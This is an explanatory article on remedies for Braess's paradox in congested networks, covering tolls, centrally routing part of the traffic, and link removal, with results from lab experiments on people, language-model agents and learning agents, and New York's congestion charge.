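# Remedies for Braess's paradox: tolls, central routing of part of the traffic, and removing links

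## Braess's paradox, and whether people and AI agents fall into it

In Braess's paradox, adding a link to a network can slow every user down when each picks their own fastest route. Conversely, closing a link can make everyone faster. The German mathematician Dietrich Braess published the paradox in 1968 with road traffic in mind, but it can also occur in other networks whose links slow down as they fill up, such as data networks where routers choose the paths.

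Planners' three main remedies are to charge users for the delay they cause, to put part of the traffic under a central controller, and to remove the harmful link. The theory behind all three assumes that users reach an equilibrium, so how well it applies depends largely on whether people and AI agents do.

### The four-node network

Braess's example is a network with a start, an end and two points in between, V and W. Each link has a delay function, which gives the time it takes to cross the link for a given amount of traffic. One unit of traffic travels from start to end, divided among so many users that no single user affects the delays.

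The upper route goes through V. Its first link takes time x when a share x of the traffic uses it, and its second link always takes 1. The lower route goes through W and has the same two kinds of link in the opposite order. The traffic splits evenly, so each user takes 1/2 + 1 = 3/2. If more than half chose one route, that route would be slower and some of its users would switch.

Adding a bridge, a link from V to W that takes no time, lets a user go from the start to V, cross to W and continue to the end. The first user to try this takes 1/2 + 0 + 1/2 = 1, down from 3/2, and others follow. Once everyone uses the bridge, each of the two links that slow down with traffic carries the whole unit of traffic and takes 1, so every user takes 1 + 0 + 1 = 2.

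No user gains by leaving:

- A user at V can skip the bridge and go straight to the end. That takes 1, and so does crossing the bridge and using the full link from W.
- A user at the start can go straight to W. That takes 1, and so does the full link to V followed by the bridge.

All three routes therefore take 2. The bridge route is also never slower than the alternatives, whatever the other users do, because a link with delay x takes at most 1 when there is only one unit of traffic. If everyone agreed to avoid the bridge, they would all be back at 3/2, but each could then save time by breaking the agreement.

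Traffic is at equilibrium when no user can lower their cost by changing only their own route. The optimal flow is the traffic pattern with the lowest total travel time, and in Braess's network it leaves the bridge empty. If a share p of the traffic uses the bridge and the rest divides evenly between the outer routes, the average travel time is 3/2 + p²/2, which is lowest at p = 0. The price of anarchy is the total travel time at equilibrium divided by that of the optimal flow, here 2 divided by 3/2, or 4/3.

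*On Information Controls* (2026) points out that the result is the same if the bridge was always there and drivers have only now learned of it.

### How large the loss can be

An older example, from the economist Arthur Pigou, shows the same inefficiency without the paradox. Two parallel links join the start to the end. One always takes 1, and the other takes x, the fraction of traffic using it. The second link is never slower than the first, so at equilibrium everyone uses it and every trip takes 1. A planner would minimise the average travel time, x² + (1 − x), by sending half the traffic down each link, for an average of 3/4. The price of anarchy is again 4/3. In both networks, users consider their own travel time but not the delay they cause others.

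A theorem that Tim Roughgarden and Éva Tardos proved in 2002 explains why the two figures agree. If every delay function is linear (of the form ax + b, with a and b not negative), the price of anarchy is at most 4/3 in a network of any size. So with linear delays, even a perfect remedy can cut total travel time by no more than a quarter.

No such bound holds for arbitrary delay functions. If x in Pigou's example is replaced with x to the power 100, everyone still uses that link at equilibrium, and the travel time is still 1. But if a planner moves 5% of the traffic to the other link, the time on the crowded one drops to about 0.006 and the average to about 0.056. The price of anarchy is then around 18, and it grows without limit as the exponent rises. Roads and servers close to capacity tend to slow down steeply, so their inefficiency can be worse than in the linear case.

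### People and GPT-4o agents on the same network

Rapoport, Kugler, Dugar and colleagues (2009) tested the paradox in a laboratory in *Choice of Routes in Congested Traffic Networks*. Eighteen participants chose routes for 40 rounds on a version of Braess's network. On two of the links, each user loses 10 points multiplied by the number of users on that link. On two others, each user loses a flat 210. Without the bridge, nine people take each route and lose 300 points each. With it, all 18 take the bridge at equilibrium and lose 360 each. The incentive to take the bridge is stronger here than in the textbook version, because a user never loses more than 180 points on a crowded link. Whatever the others choose, a participant loses at least 30 fewer points on the bridge route than on either alternative.

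People behaved roughly as the theory predicts. Without the bridge, they divided almost exactly evenly on average. With the bridge, an average of 14.8 of the 18 used it each round, and play moved toward equilibrium over the rounds. At that average split, each person pays at least about 337 points, so the bridge added more than half of the 60 points it would add at full equilibrium.

Goodyear, Guo and Johari (2025), in *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior*, repeated the experiment with 18 agents running on GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI. The network, the number of rounds and nearly all the instructions were the same. A language model has no memory between calls, so the experimenters had to describe the past rounds to it each time, and they varied this description in three ways. An agent saw either the full chat so far, including its own earlier reasoning, or a summary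 of the results. It saw either everyone's route choices or only its own. And it saw either its payoffs or its regrets, where regret is the gap between the payoff it got and the best it could have got that round.

The number of agents on the bridge ranged from 4.7 to 17.7, depending only on this description.

| What each agent saw of past rounds | Agents on the bridge (of 18) | Estimated cost with the bridge | Estimated cost without it |
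|---|---|---|---|
| Full chat, everyone's choices, payoffs | 4.7 | 349 | 359 |
| Full chat, own choices, payoffs | 8.3 | 325 | 358 |
| Full chat, everyone's choices, regrets | 9.9 | 329 | 350 |
| Full chat, own choices, regrets | 17.5 | 353 | 371 |
| Summary, everyone's choices, payoffs | 10.9 | 319 | 314 |
| Summary, own choices, payoffs | 15.9 | 347 | 306 |
| Summary, everyone's choices, regrets | 17.4 | 357 | 310 |
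| Summary, own choices, regrets | 17.7 | 358 | 306 |
| Equilibrium | 18 | 360 | 300 |

The two cost columns are estimates based on the network's delay functions and the average and spread of route choices that Goodyear and colleagues report, assuming the spread is variation from round to round. Without the bridge, the average cost is 300 + (10/9)d² when one route has d users more than an even split of nine, so large swings raise it substantially, to about 354 at d = 7.

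The full-chat agents did swing like that. Without the bridge, only about 15% of them were on the emptier route in a typical round, compared with 50% at equilibrium and about 40% for agents with summaries. The full-chat agents tended to react only to the latest round. In one case, an agent correctly expected the others to leave the crowded route, then switched along with them. By the estimates above, this swinging lost the full-chat agents 83% to 118% of the 60 points they should have gained from not having the bridge. Agents with summaries lost 10% to 23%.

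In all four full-chat conditions, the agents seem to have done worse without the bridge than with it, so removing it would not have helped them. In the summary conditions the paradox reappeared, though only barely where agents saw everyone's choices along with their payoffs.

Feedback on regret pushed the agents most strongly toward the bridge, because the bridge route always has zero regret. Feedback that helps each agent find its own best choice therefore led the group to the outcome that is worse for all of them.

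### Newer models on two roads

Nobody appears to have repeated the Braess experiment with newer models. The closest evidence comes from a game with two identical roads, the problem agents face once a planner removes the bridge. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), 50 agents running on GPT-5.4 mini chose between the roads for 60 rounds. A road takes 60 minutes if half the agents use it and 100 if all of them do.

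When agents knew only their own recent travel times, 99% of them changed roads every round, and the average trip took 96 minutes. GPT-4o, a model two years older, showed the same swing. Publishing both roads' times from the day before lowered the average to 71 minutes, and naming the less crowded road lowered it to 64. When the experimenters added a sentence warning that many drivers would see the tip and switch, about 96% of the agents stayed on one road and the average rose to 95 minutes. At a split of 47 to 3, an agent on the crowded road could have cut its trip from 95 minutes to 26 by moving alone. The pattern is therefore stable but not an equilibrium, so a theory that assumes equilibrium can't explain it.

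More reasoning did not reliably fix the problem. It lowered GPT-5.4 mini's average under the warning to between 70 and 75 minutes. But GPT-6 Luna, a newer model, got stuck on one road at its default reasoning setting even without the warning, at 92 minutes. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash also moved away from the emptier road under the warning, but they did not lock onto one road and lost only about 3 to 5 minutes. The prompts told every agent to consider how others might react, which may have encouraged this second-guessing.

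Twelve groups of 20 people played the same game and averaged 62 minutes, about what they would have averaged if they had chosen by coin flip. Some people consistently followed the reports and others consistently went against them, which may have kept the roads balanced. The GPT agents were much more alike. When 5 people shared the roads with 15 agents, the people learned to take the road that the agents avoided and averaged 44 minutes, while the agents averaged 80.

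*LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning with Representative Agents for Traffic Modeling* (2025), however, cites a two-route experiment in which language-model travellers did converge to equal travel times over 20 days. The set-up probably accounts for much of the difference. In *How a shared state is described determines whether AI agents synchronize* (2026), Ezaki and colleagues had agents move around a circle after reading descriptions of the others' positions. Every group of GPT agents synchronized when given numerical summaries, and none did when given histograms. With Claude agents the effect could be reversed, so a description that stabilizes one model's agents may destabilize another's.

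Identical inputs are a large part of the problem. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, gave agents jobs to run on two servers. In one test, nine jobs remained, and one server had room for six and the other for two. Once the agents running on Claude Haiku 5.5 knew that the larger server could recover from a failure, and saw proof that it had, all nine chose it in all 24 trials, so only six jobs finished when eight could have. In another test, the experimenters gave each agent in a group a different number, with no instruction on how to use it. Agents running on GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite then spread their requests across the servers and finished more jobs.

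### Agents that learn by trial and error

Many automated systems are more likely to choose routes with a learning algorithm than with a language model. A common one is Q-learning, in which the agent keeps an estimate of each route's travel time and usually takes the route with the lowest estimate. After each trip, it moves the estimate for that route a fraction of the way toward the time the trip took. This fraction is called the learning rate. Occasionally the agent tries a route at random.

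*Cycles and collusion in congestion games under Q-learning* (Carissimo, Nagler and Nax, 2025) simulates 100 Q-learning agents on Braess's four-node network for 100,000 rounds. Depending on the settings, the agents either settled near the equilibrium, where everyone's travel time is 2, or cycled. In a cycle, the average travel time drops suddenly toward the optimal 3/2, then slowly rises back to 2. The cycles occur because an agent updates its estimate only for the route it has just taken. Its estimates for the other routes become outdated, and many agents can abandon the bridge at about the same time. When agents updated their estimates for the routes they had not taken as quickly as for their own, the cycles disappeared and the agents returned to the equilibrium.

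Fast learning, with a rate of about 0.6 to 0.8, gave the lowest average travel times, but it can't replace a remedy for the paradox because self-interested designers would choose other rates. If everyone else's agents learn at a rate of 0.6, a designer does best with a rate near 0.01, which lets one agent benefit from the others' movements. Carissimo and colleagues found no common setting that designers would all want to keep. When designers choose freely, they end up with a mix of settings that gives travel times little better than if every agent took the bridge.

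Differences in learning speed also affect whose trips get longer. Michailidis, Ghebreab and Santos (2026), in *Inequality in Congestion Games with Learning Agents*, studied a variant of Braess's network in which two groups of 100 Q-learning agents start from different places. They calculated that adding a bridge raises equilibrium travel time by a third for both groups. When both groups learned at the same speed, their travel times stayed about equal, and total travel time ended up between the optimum and the equilibrium. When one group learned up to five times faster than the other, the slower-learning group had longer trips after the bridge opened, and the gap persisted to the end of the runs. Total travel time was much the same in both cases, so a planner who tracked only the total would miss the gap between the groups.

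## Tolls: charging users for the delay they cause

A toll can make users take into account the delay they cause others. Pigou suggested the idea in 1920. In 1956 Martin Beckmann, C. B. McGuire and Christopher Winsten proved that, with the right charge on every link, users who choose their own routes produce the optimal flow. Users may still be no better off, because they now pay tolls as well.

### The marginal-cost toll

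The marginal-cost toll on a link is

τ = f · ℓ′(f)

Here f is the amount of traffic the link carries in the optimal flow, ℓ is its delay function, and ℓ′(f) is the slope of ℓ at f, the added delay per unit of extra traffic. One more user delays each of the others in proportion to ℓ′(f), and f measures how many others there are, so the product f·ℓ′(f) is the total extra delay that user causes them.

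Users spend a total time of f · ℓ(f) on a link. A little extra traffic raises this total at the rate ℓ(f) + f · ℓ′(f), where the first term is the new user's own delay and the second is the delay added for everyone else. The sum of these rates along a route is the route's full effect on total travel time. In the optimal flow, all routes in use have the same full effect and no unused route has a smaller one, since otherwise a planner could lower the total by moving a few users. With the toll in place, a route's delay plus toll equals its full effect. Every user in the optimal flow is therefore already on a route with the smallest delay plus toll, so the optimal flow is an equilibrium.

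In Pigou's two-link example, the optimal flow puts half the traffic on the link with delay x. The slope of that delay is 1, so the toll is 1/2 × 1 = 1/2. A user of that link spends 1/2 in time and 1/2 in toll, the same total as on the link that always takes 1.

### Who gets the money

In the optimal flow on Braess's network, the two congestible links each carry half the traffic, so each gets a toll of 1/2. The other links have constant delays and get no toll. An outer route then costs 3/2 in time and 1/2 in toll, for a total of 2. The bridge route takes only 1 in time but crosses both tolled links, so it also costs 2. If a share p of users took the bridge, their cost would rise to 2 + p, against 2 + p/2 on the outer routes, so they would switch back. The bridge therefore stays empty, and travel time falls from 2 to 3/2, but each user's total cost, including the toll, remains 2.

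A toll of 1/2 on the bridge alone produces the same traffic. The bridge route then costs 1 in travel time plus the 1/2 toll, which is no better than the 3/2 on the outer routes, so nobody uses the bridge and nobody pays the toll. Each user's cost falls to 3/2.

Tolls on the congestible links therefore help users only if the money comes back to them. Refunding 1/2 to each user would bring the cost down to 3/2. The refund must not depend on the route taken, or it would cancel the toll. Sometimes no refund is possible, for instance when the "toll" is a deliberate delay.

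*Improving the Price of Anarchy for Selfish Routing via Coordination Mechanisms* points out that marginal-cost tolls can double users' costs, as they do in Pigou's network when traffic is light.

In the example from that 2012 paper, the total traffic r is at most 1/2, and everyone already takes the link with delay x, which is optimal. The toll changes no one's route, but it raises each user's combined delay and toll from r to 2r.

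### What tolls can do without refunds

In *How Much Can Taxes Help Selfish Routing?*, Cole, Dodis and Roughgarden (2005) counted unrefunded tolls as a cost to users. They proved that marginal-cost tolls never lower users' total cost of delay plus tolls if all delays are linear and all traffic has the same start and end.

The proof compares the tolled network with a steeper one:

1. A link with delay ax + b gets a toll of af, so its user cost is 2af + b. User cost in the tolled network is therefore the same as in an untolled network where every link has delay 2ax + b.
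2. Send only half the traffic through this steeper network, in the same proportions as in the original equilibrium. Every link then takes exactly as long as it did originally, so this is an equilibrium with the original user cost.
3. Adding the other half of the traffic can't lower the cost, because with one start and one end, equilibrium cost never falls as traffic grows. User cost with the tolls is therefore at least as high as without them.

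Other tolls can help, as the charge on the bridge does. A high enough toll closes a link, so tolls can lower user cost at least as much as removing links can. With linear delays, they can't lower it any further. To see why, suppose some set of tolls lowered user cost more than removing any links could. Among the sets that lower it the most, take the one with the smallest total. Cole and colleagues show that, in the smallest network where this could happen, user cost changes in proportion to any small change in one toll. Lowering a toll slightly must raise user cost, because otherwise a set with a smaller total would do at least as well. But then raising that toll slightly must lower user cost, which contradicts the assumption that no set does better.

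Nonlinear delays change this. A simplified version of one of their examples has two units of traffic on Braess's network. The congestible links have delay (x/2)¹⁰, the other two outer links have delay 1 + x¹⁰, and the bridge takes no time. Without tolls, everyone takes the bridge and user cost is 2. Closing the bridge puts one unit of traffic on each outer route and raises user cost slightly above 2, and no other deletion brings it below 2. A toll of 1 on the bridge keeps a third of the traffic on it and cuts everyone's cost to about 1.03, including the toll. The network works best with some traffic on the bridge, which can't be achieved by deleting links. In a network with n nodes, tolls can cut user cost by a factor of up to n/2 (rounded down) even when no deletion helps.

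Cole and colleagues left open whether tolls can beat deletion, and whether marginal-cost tolls can lower user cost, when delays are ordinary polynomials or other convex functions (ones that never flatten out as traffic grows). Small examples show that both can happen:

- **Tolls against deletion.** Replace the exponent 10 above with 2. The toll still lowers user cost, from 2 to 17/9 (about 1.89), and deletion still doesn't help.
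- **Marginal-cost tolls.** Send one unit of traffic through Braess's network with delay x²⁰ on the congestible links, x on the bridge and a constant 2 on the other two links. Without tolls, everyone takes the bridge at a cost of 3. With marginal-cost tolls, about 68% take it and user cost is about 2.64.

According to the review in *Demand-Independent Optimal Tolls* (2017), Karakostas and Kolliopoulos showed in 2005 that for large classes of delay functions, total user cost with tolls is at most a bounded multiple of the optimal travel time. There still seems to be no general result on how much tolls can help in the worst case for networks with many starts and destinations. Even with one start and one destination, computing the best unrefunded tolls is hard, for much the same reason as finding the best links to remove.

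### Users who value time differently

The results so far assume that one unit of toll deters every user as much as one unit of delay. *Pricing Network Edges for Heterogeneous Selfish Users* (Cole, Dodis and Roughgarden, 2003) instead lets each user minimise delay + α × toll, where α is larger for people who care more about money. It proves that charging everyone the same toll on a given link can still make the optimal flow an equilibrium, as long as everyone cares at least a little about money. Fleischer, Jain and Mahdian extended the result to networks with many starts and destinations in 2004.

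To set these tolls, the planner must know how α varies among users. In Pigou's example, the planner wants exactly half the users to leave the congestible link, so the toll has to be 1/(2α), where α is the median user's value. If the planner assumes that α is 1 for everyone and charges 1/2, but α is really 2 for everyone, all the users leave the link and the average travel time is 1, as bad as with no toll. Even with the right toll, the users who stay on the faster link are those who mind paying least.

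A planner who knows neither the users nor the network can't be sure that tolls won't make traffic worse. Philip Brown and Jason Marden, in *Can Taxes Improve Congestion on All Networks?* (2019), studied rules that set each link's toll without using information about the rest of the network. Any such rule that improves traffic on one network makes it worse on another, unless the networks consist only of parallel links.

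How much this matters in practice is less clear. In the 2025 workshop paper *Scaling Marginal Cost Tolling to Address Heterogeneity under Imperfect Information*, Rosseau, Turrini and colleagues multiplied every marginal-cost toll by one common factor and simulated users with mixed preferences. The users switched to their cheapest routes, and only the toll-setter could learn, by trying different factors. On Braess's network and five larger versions of it, tolls a fifth of the usual size brought total travel time to within 12% of the optimum, compared with about 33% above it without tolls. A wide range of scaling factors also helped on a model of the road network in Sioux Falls, South Dakota.

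These small charges are larger than they sound, because the formula that Rosseau and colleagues use also charges each user an amount equal to the link's whole delay, and that part doesn't shrink with the factor. They also show that a badly chosen factor can do unlimited damage by pushing everyone off a good road onto a very slow one. They advise starting with small tolls and raising them gradually.

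### New York's congestion charge

In January 2025, New York City began charging drivers to enter Manhattan south of 60th Street. The toll for a car is $9 a day at peak hours, which run from 5 am to 9 pm on weekdays and 9 am to 9 pm on weekends. It is 75% lower at other times. The toll for taxis is $0.75 per trip, and for rideshare cars it is $1.50.

*The Network-Wide Effects of Congestion Pricing* (Cook, Kreidieh and colleagues, 2026), the latest evaluation, uses Google Maps data to compare New York with a blend of other large US cities. Speeds in the zone rose by 11% on average. The gain was 15% in the first four months and 10% after that, perhaps because some drivers came back once they learned the roads were faster. The researchers detected no effect on fine-particle pollution, foot traffic, or spending in shops and restaurants.

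Traffic also got faster just outside the zone, though many economists had been unsure before the launch whether it would get worse there. Speeds rose by 6.4% on roads where at least 80% of drivers had also been crossing the zone. Trips entirely outside the zone became 0.4% to 1.9% faster.

Most of the benefit went to people who didn't pay. The team's slides for an earlier draft, *The Short(ish)-Run Effects of Congestion Pricing in New York City*, value an hour of a driver's time at $40 and leave out any benefit from the revenue:

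| Private car trips | Trips per day | Hours saved per day | Net effect on drivers per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priced | 274,000 | 12,780 | –$1.7 million |
| Unpriced | 27.3 million | 89,930 | +$3.6 million |

A priced trip saved just under three minutes on average and cost $7.90, so a driver would have to value time at about $169 an hour to break even. Unpriced trips saved only about 12 seconds each, but there were a hundred times as many.

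New York's congestion charge raised $500 million for trains and buses in its first year, according to *Second Circuit rejects last-ditch bid to pause NYC congestion toll* (Uebelacker, 2026). The drivers who pay get that money back only to the extent that they benefit from better transit, so they are in much the same position as users facing unrefunded tolls in the theory. The charge remains in force. In November 2026 a federal judge rejected the Trump administration's attempt to end it, according to Political Wire's *Judge Blocks Trump From Killing NYC Congestion Pricing* (2026), which cites The Wall Street Journal.

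A charge for entering a zone is a crude substitute for a toll on each link. A driver pays the same for driving one block inside the zone as for circling there all day, and pays nothing on the roads outside. *For Whom the Bridge Tolls* explains that ideal tolls would require live traffic data and each driver's route, which are costly to collect, and that people often reject GPS-based schemes over privacy.

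A zone charge can also work by discouraging trips, whereas the theory above holds total traffic fixed. *Congestion Games with Heterogeneous Valuations* (2026) gives an example in which people can stay home. The delay on a road equals the share of people who drive, and people value the trip at anything from 0 to 1. Without a toll, the half who value the trip most drive. A marginal-cost toll reduces this to the top third and raises the value of all trips minus the total delay from 1/8 to 1/6. But the toll collects 1/9, so without a refund users are left with 1/18, less than half of the 1/8 they had without the toll.

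### Pricing AI agents' use of shared computing

AI agents that call the same servers can slow each other down, much as drivers do. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) surveys ways to price this congestion. Providers usually charge by the token, the small unit of text that a language model processes. A flat price per token doesn't rise when the servers are overloaded, so it gives an agent no reason to wait for a quieter time.

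Several recent proposals would tax AI use for reasons other than congestion. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) considers taxes on tokens, on data-center computing, and on the electricity and water that AI uses. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) discusses similar taxes as a way to reward efficiency. These taxes might reduce total demand, but a tax that doesn't rise with a server's load can't steer agents from a busy server to a quiet one.

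Prices that respond to load exist mainly in simulations. In *Agentic Service Markets Across the Computing Continuum* (2026), simulated agents bid for computing, and the price at each node adjusts to the gap between demand and capacity. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026), language-model agents bid for a single resource, and each receives a share proportional to its bid. In theory, selfish bidders in this game can lose up to a quarter of the achievable value.

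The closest thing to a marginal-cost toll on learning agents is a penalty tested on automated vehicles. *Autonomous vehicles need social awareness to find optima in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2025) subtracts the delay a vehicle causes others from the reward it learns from. Average travel times fell from over 70 seconds to 57 for the automated vehicles and 51 for human drivers. The equilibrium in that small network was already the optimal flow, so the result shows that the charge helped the vehicles learn faster, but it doesn't show that the charge can overcome a conflict like the one in Braess's network. A follow-up, *Collective Autonomous Vehicle Routing Needs Social Awareness for Coexistence with Human Drivers* (2026), applies the method to real road networks, where selfish automated vehicles can save time while delaying human drivers.

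A toll can work only if it is part of the agent's objective. The designer of a vehicle that learns from rewards can add the toll to the reward directly. A language-model agent whose operator pays the toll may have no reason to save money unless its instructions mention the cost. Even then, the wording could matter a great deal, as it did in the experiment by Goodyear and colleagues. Nobody appears to have tested whether a toll on the bridge would keep language-model agents off it.

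## Stackelberg routing: controlling part of the traffic

A central planner who can't charge tolls may still be able to choose routes for some users. In Stackelberg routing, the planner first fixes the routes of a share γ of the traffic, called the controlled share. The remaining users then choose their own routes until they reach an equilibrium. The planner moves only once, so it has to predict how they will respond. This method needs no payments, but the controlled users have to follow their assigned routes.

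Stackelberg routing is named after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, who studied markets in which one firm moves first. In 1997 Korilis, Lazar and Orda applied the idea to data networks and worked out when a controller can bring about the optimal flow. *Stackelberg Routing in Arbitrary Networks* (Bonifaci, Harks and Schäfer, 2010) gives the example of an internet provider that sets the routes of some of the traffic crossing its network. Roughgarden later asked how close a controller with a given share of the traffic can get to the optimal flow when it can't be reached.

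A controller that correctly predicts how the other users will respond can always avoid making things worse. It can split its own traffic among the routes in the same proportions as the original equilibrium, and the users who choose their own routes will then reproduce the rest of that equilibrium.

### Control on the two small networks

In Pigou's network, the controller should send its traffic down the slow link, where the travel time is always 1. If the controlled share γ is at most 1/2, all the free users choose the other link and have a travel time of 1 − γ each, so the total travel time is γ + (1 − γ)². This total falls from 1 without control to 13/16 at γ = 1/4 and to the optimal 3/4 at γ = 1/2. The controlled users still have a travel time of 1, while the free users' travel time falls to 1/2 at γ = 1/2.

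If a controller with half the traffic planned as if there were no free users, it would put all of its traffic on the faster link. The free users would join it there, and the total would stay at 1.

In Braess's network, the controller does best by dividing its traffic evenly between the two outer routes. Free users all take the bridge, which is always their fastest option. Each congestible link then carries 1 − γ/2, so a free user takes 2 − γ and a controlled user takes 2 − γ/2. The total travel time is 2 − γ + γ²/2.

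| Controlled share γ | Time of a controlled user | Time of a free user | Total travel time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 2 | 2 |
| 1/4 | 1.875 | 1.75 | 1.781 |
| 1/2 | 1.75 | 1.5 | 1.625 |
| 3/4 | 1.625 | 1.25 | 1.531 |
| 1 | 1.5 | – | 1.5 |

Controlling half the traffic achieves three quarters of the possible saving. The optimum requires controlling everyone, because any free user will take the bridge. Controlled users have a shorter travel time than the 2 they would face without a controller, but each saves less than a free user does. A controlled user could save a further γ/2 by taking the bridge, so the temptation to disobey grows with the controlled share γ.

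A fleet operator who cares only about its own vehicles would choose the same split on this network. Moving one vehicle to the bridge saves that vehicle γ/2 but adds the same amount to the total travel time of the rest of the fleet. But in Pigou's network, the operator would send only half its fleet down the slow link. If the fleet made up half of all traffic, the total travel time would then be 13/16 instead of 3/4.

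### Filling the slowest links first

Roughgarden's main procedure for parallel links, where every route is a single link from start to end, is "largest latency first" (latency is another word for delay):

1. Compute the optimal flow for all the traffic, controlled and free.
2. Rank the links by how long they take in that flow, slowest first.
3. Put controlled traffic on the slowest link until it carries its optimal amount, then move on to the next slowest, and so on until the controlled traffic runs out.

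Free users avoid slow links and crowd onto fast ones, so the controller sends its own traffic over the slow links. Roughgarden proved that total delay is then at most 1/γ times the optimum for any delay functions, where γ is the fraction of traffic controlled. Without control, the ratio of total delay to the optimum has no upper limit.

Swamy gives a shorter proof in *The Effectiveness of Stackelberg Strategies and Tolls for Network Congestion Games*. Let the total traffic be 1, and let T be the optimal flow's travel time on the last link to receive controlled traffic.

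1. All the controlled traffic is on links that take at least T in the optimal flow, so the optimal total is at least γT.
2. Free users take at most T each. If they took longer, that last link and every faster one would be carrying more than its optimal amount. The slower links already carry at least theirs, so there would be more traffic than exists.
3. No link with controlled traffic is slower than in the optimal flow, so the controlled users' combined time is at most the optimal total.
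4. The free users add at most (1 − γ)T, which by step 1 is at most (1 − γ)/γ times the optimal total. Adding the two parts gives 1/γ times the optimum.

No other procedure can guarantee a ratio better than 1/γ. Suppose γ = 1/2, one link always takes 1, and the other has delay (2x)ᵖ. Whatever the controller does, free users join the second link until it carries half the traffic and also takes 1, so the total travel time is 1. In the optimal flow, slightly less than half the traffic uses the second link. For large p, those users need almost no time, and the total is just above 1/2. The ratio of the two totals therefore approaches 2, which is 1/γ.

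With linear delays, Roughgarden proved a better guarantee of 4/(3 + γ). This falls from 4/3 without control to 8/7 at γ = 1/2, and the example above attains the 8/7 bound when p = 1. Swamy covers the cases in between. On parallel links, largest latency first reduces the price of anarchy from ρ, its worst value for a given type of delay function, to at most γ + (1 − γ)ρ. For quadratic delays, where ρ is about 1.63, controlling half the traffic keeps the total delay within about 31% of the optimum.

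Some networks don't improve steadily with γ, even though the guarantee does. On two parallel links with delays of 1 and 2x, a controller with half the traffic or less has no effect on the total delay, because the free users offset its choices. Above half, the total delay starts to fall, and at three quarters it is optimal. Sharma and Williamson studied the smallest share that helps, for parallel links with linear delays. Kaporis and Spirakis showed how to efficiently compute the smallest share that can force the optimal flow. In Braess's network, controlling any share of the traffic reduces the total delay, but reaching the optimum requires controlling all of it.

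Largest latency first isn't always the best use of a given share. With three links that take x, 1 + x and 1 + x, and γ = 1/6, the procedure puts all its traffic on one of the two slower links, for a total travel time of 8/9. Splitting that traffic evenly between the two slower links gives 7/8. Finding the best strategy is NP-hard even for parallel links with linear delays, because the controller has to decide which links to take over completely, and the number of combinations grows fast with the number of links.

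However, Kumar and Marathe (2001), in *Improved Results for Stackelberg Scheduling Strategies*, gave a method that comes within any chosen percentage of the best strategy in a reasonable time, with smaller percentages taking longer. It applies to parallel links whose delays are polynomials with no negative coefficients. They also showed that a controller does at least as well if it can reroute its traffic after the others have chosen. Any advantage would last only until the free users could switch again.

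### Larger networks

Swamy extended the guarantee to series-parallel networks, which are built by repeatedly joining smaller networks end to end or side by side. On these networks, largest latency first keeps the total within 1 + 1/γ times the optimum. But Braess's paradox can't occur on them, so the result doesn't cover the cases that need a remedy.

Roughgarden had already found that the 1/γ guarantee fails on Braess's network. The congestible links take no time until they carry almost three quarters of the traffic, and then their travel time rises quickly to nearly 1. The optimal total travel time is about 1/2, but a controller with half the traffic can't get it below about 5/4, or 2.5 times the optimum.

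For any γ below 1, Bonifaci and colleagues built networks with one start and one end where the price of anarchy grows in proportion to the network's size under every strategy.

Their construction has a long route through k bottlenecks. Each bottleneck takes no time while only the long-route users are on it, but slows down as others join. Each also has a group of local users, who can use either the bottleneck or a private link that always takes 1. In the optimal flow, the local users keep to their private links and the long route takes no time. But the bottleneck never takes more than 1, so every local user the controller doesn't route will use it. Local users make up (1 + γ)/2 of all traffic, which is more than the controlled share γ, so the controller can't keep them all on their private links. The delays caused by the rest add up along the long route.

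Bonifaci and colleagues get the same result with a single start and end by connecting the groups through links that jam when traffic exceeds the intended amount.

The loss of efficiency depends heavily on the controlled share, γ. The proof implies a price of anarchy of at least about k × ((1 − γ)/(1 + γ))², where k is the number of bottlenecks in a row. With half the traffic under control, this bound is k/9, or about 11 for 100 bottlenecks. With 90% under control it is k/361, which is uninformative until there are several hundred bottlenecks, because the price of anarchy is always at least 1. The result rules out a guarantee that depends on γ alone, but it is a worst case, and real networks may behave much better.

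Bonifaci and colleagues also proved that largest latency first does have a guarantee if the bound may depend on the size of the network. With n nodes, m links and one start and end, the total is at most (n − 1)(m + 1/γ) times the optimum. For Braess's network at γ = 1/2, the bound is 21 times the optimum, which is loose, but no such bound exists when none of the traffic is controlled.

For linear delays, the price of anarchy is at most 4/3, and controlling part of the traffic lowers this bound in any network. A simple strategy called SCALE sends a fraction γ of each route's optimal flow along that route. Swamy showed that at γ = 1/2 this keeps total delay within about 1.28 times the optimum, and Karakostas and Kolliopoulos proved a somewhat tighter bound.

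Control can also be compared with building more capacity. Suppose each link behaves like a queue, with delays that rise sharply as traffic nears capacity. Bonifaci and colleagues showed that SCALE does at least as well as the original optimum if the planner also multiplies every capacity by 1 + √(1 − γ). This means doubling every capacity when the planner controls no traffic, but increasing it by only half when the planner controls three quarters of the traffic.

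Combining control with tolls removes some of the weaknesses of each. Swamy observed that adding tolls to largest latency first can produce the optimal flow on any network with one start and one end, while no user pays more than 1/γ times the optimal average travel time. Tolls alone can also produce that flow, but a user's toll can then be arbitrarily large compared with the optimal travel time.

### Vehicles that put everyone's travel time first

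Autonomous vehicles are an obvious candidate for the controlled share of traffic. *Stackelberg Routing of Autonomous Cars in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic Networks* (2022) derives bounds on the price of anarchy when a controller routes these cars using a version of the SCALE strategy.

In a simpler design without a controller, each autonomous vehicle picks the route that keeps total travel time lowest, given what everyone else is doing, while human drivers minimise their own time. Yi and Wei (2026), in *Routing Equilibrium in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic Networks with Altruistic Autonomous Agents*, worked out when this helps. It would help on the textbook Braess network, because the altruistic vehicles would take the outer routes, as a controller would direct them to. But the altruistic vehicles change nothing if every route takes the same time when empty and delays on all links grow with the same power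 of traffic.

Altruistic drivers can also increase total travel time. Yi and Wei modified Braess's network by changing the delays and adding a direct link from start to end, with delay x + 18.3. In this network, total travel time rose as the altruistic share grew from zero to about 5%.

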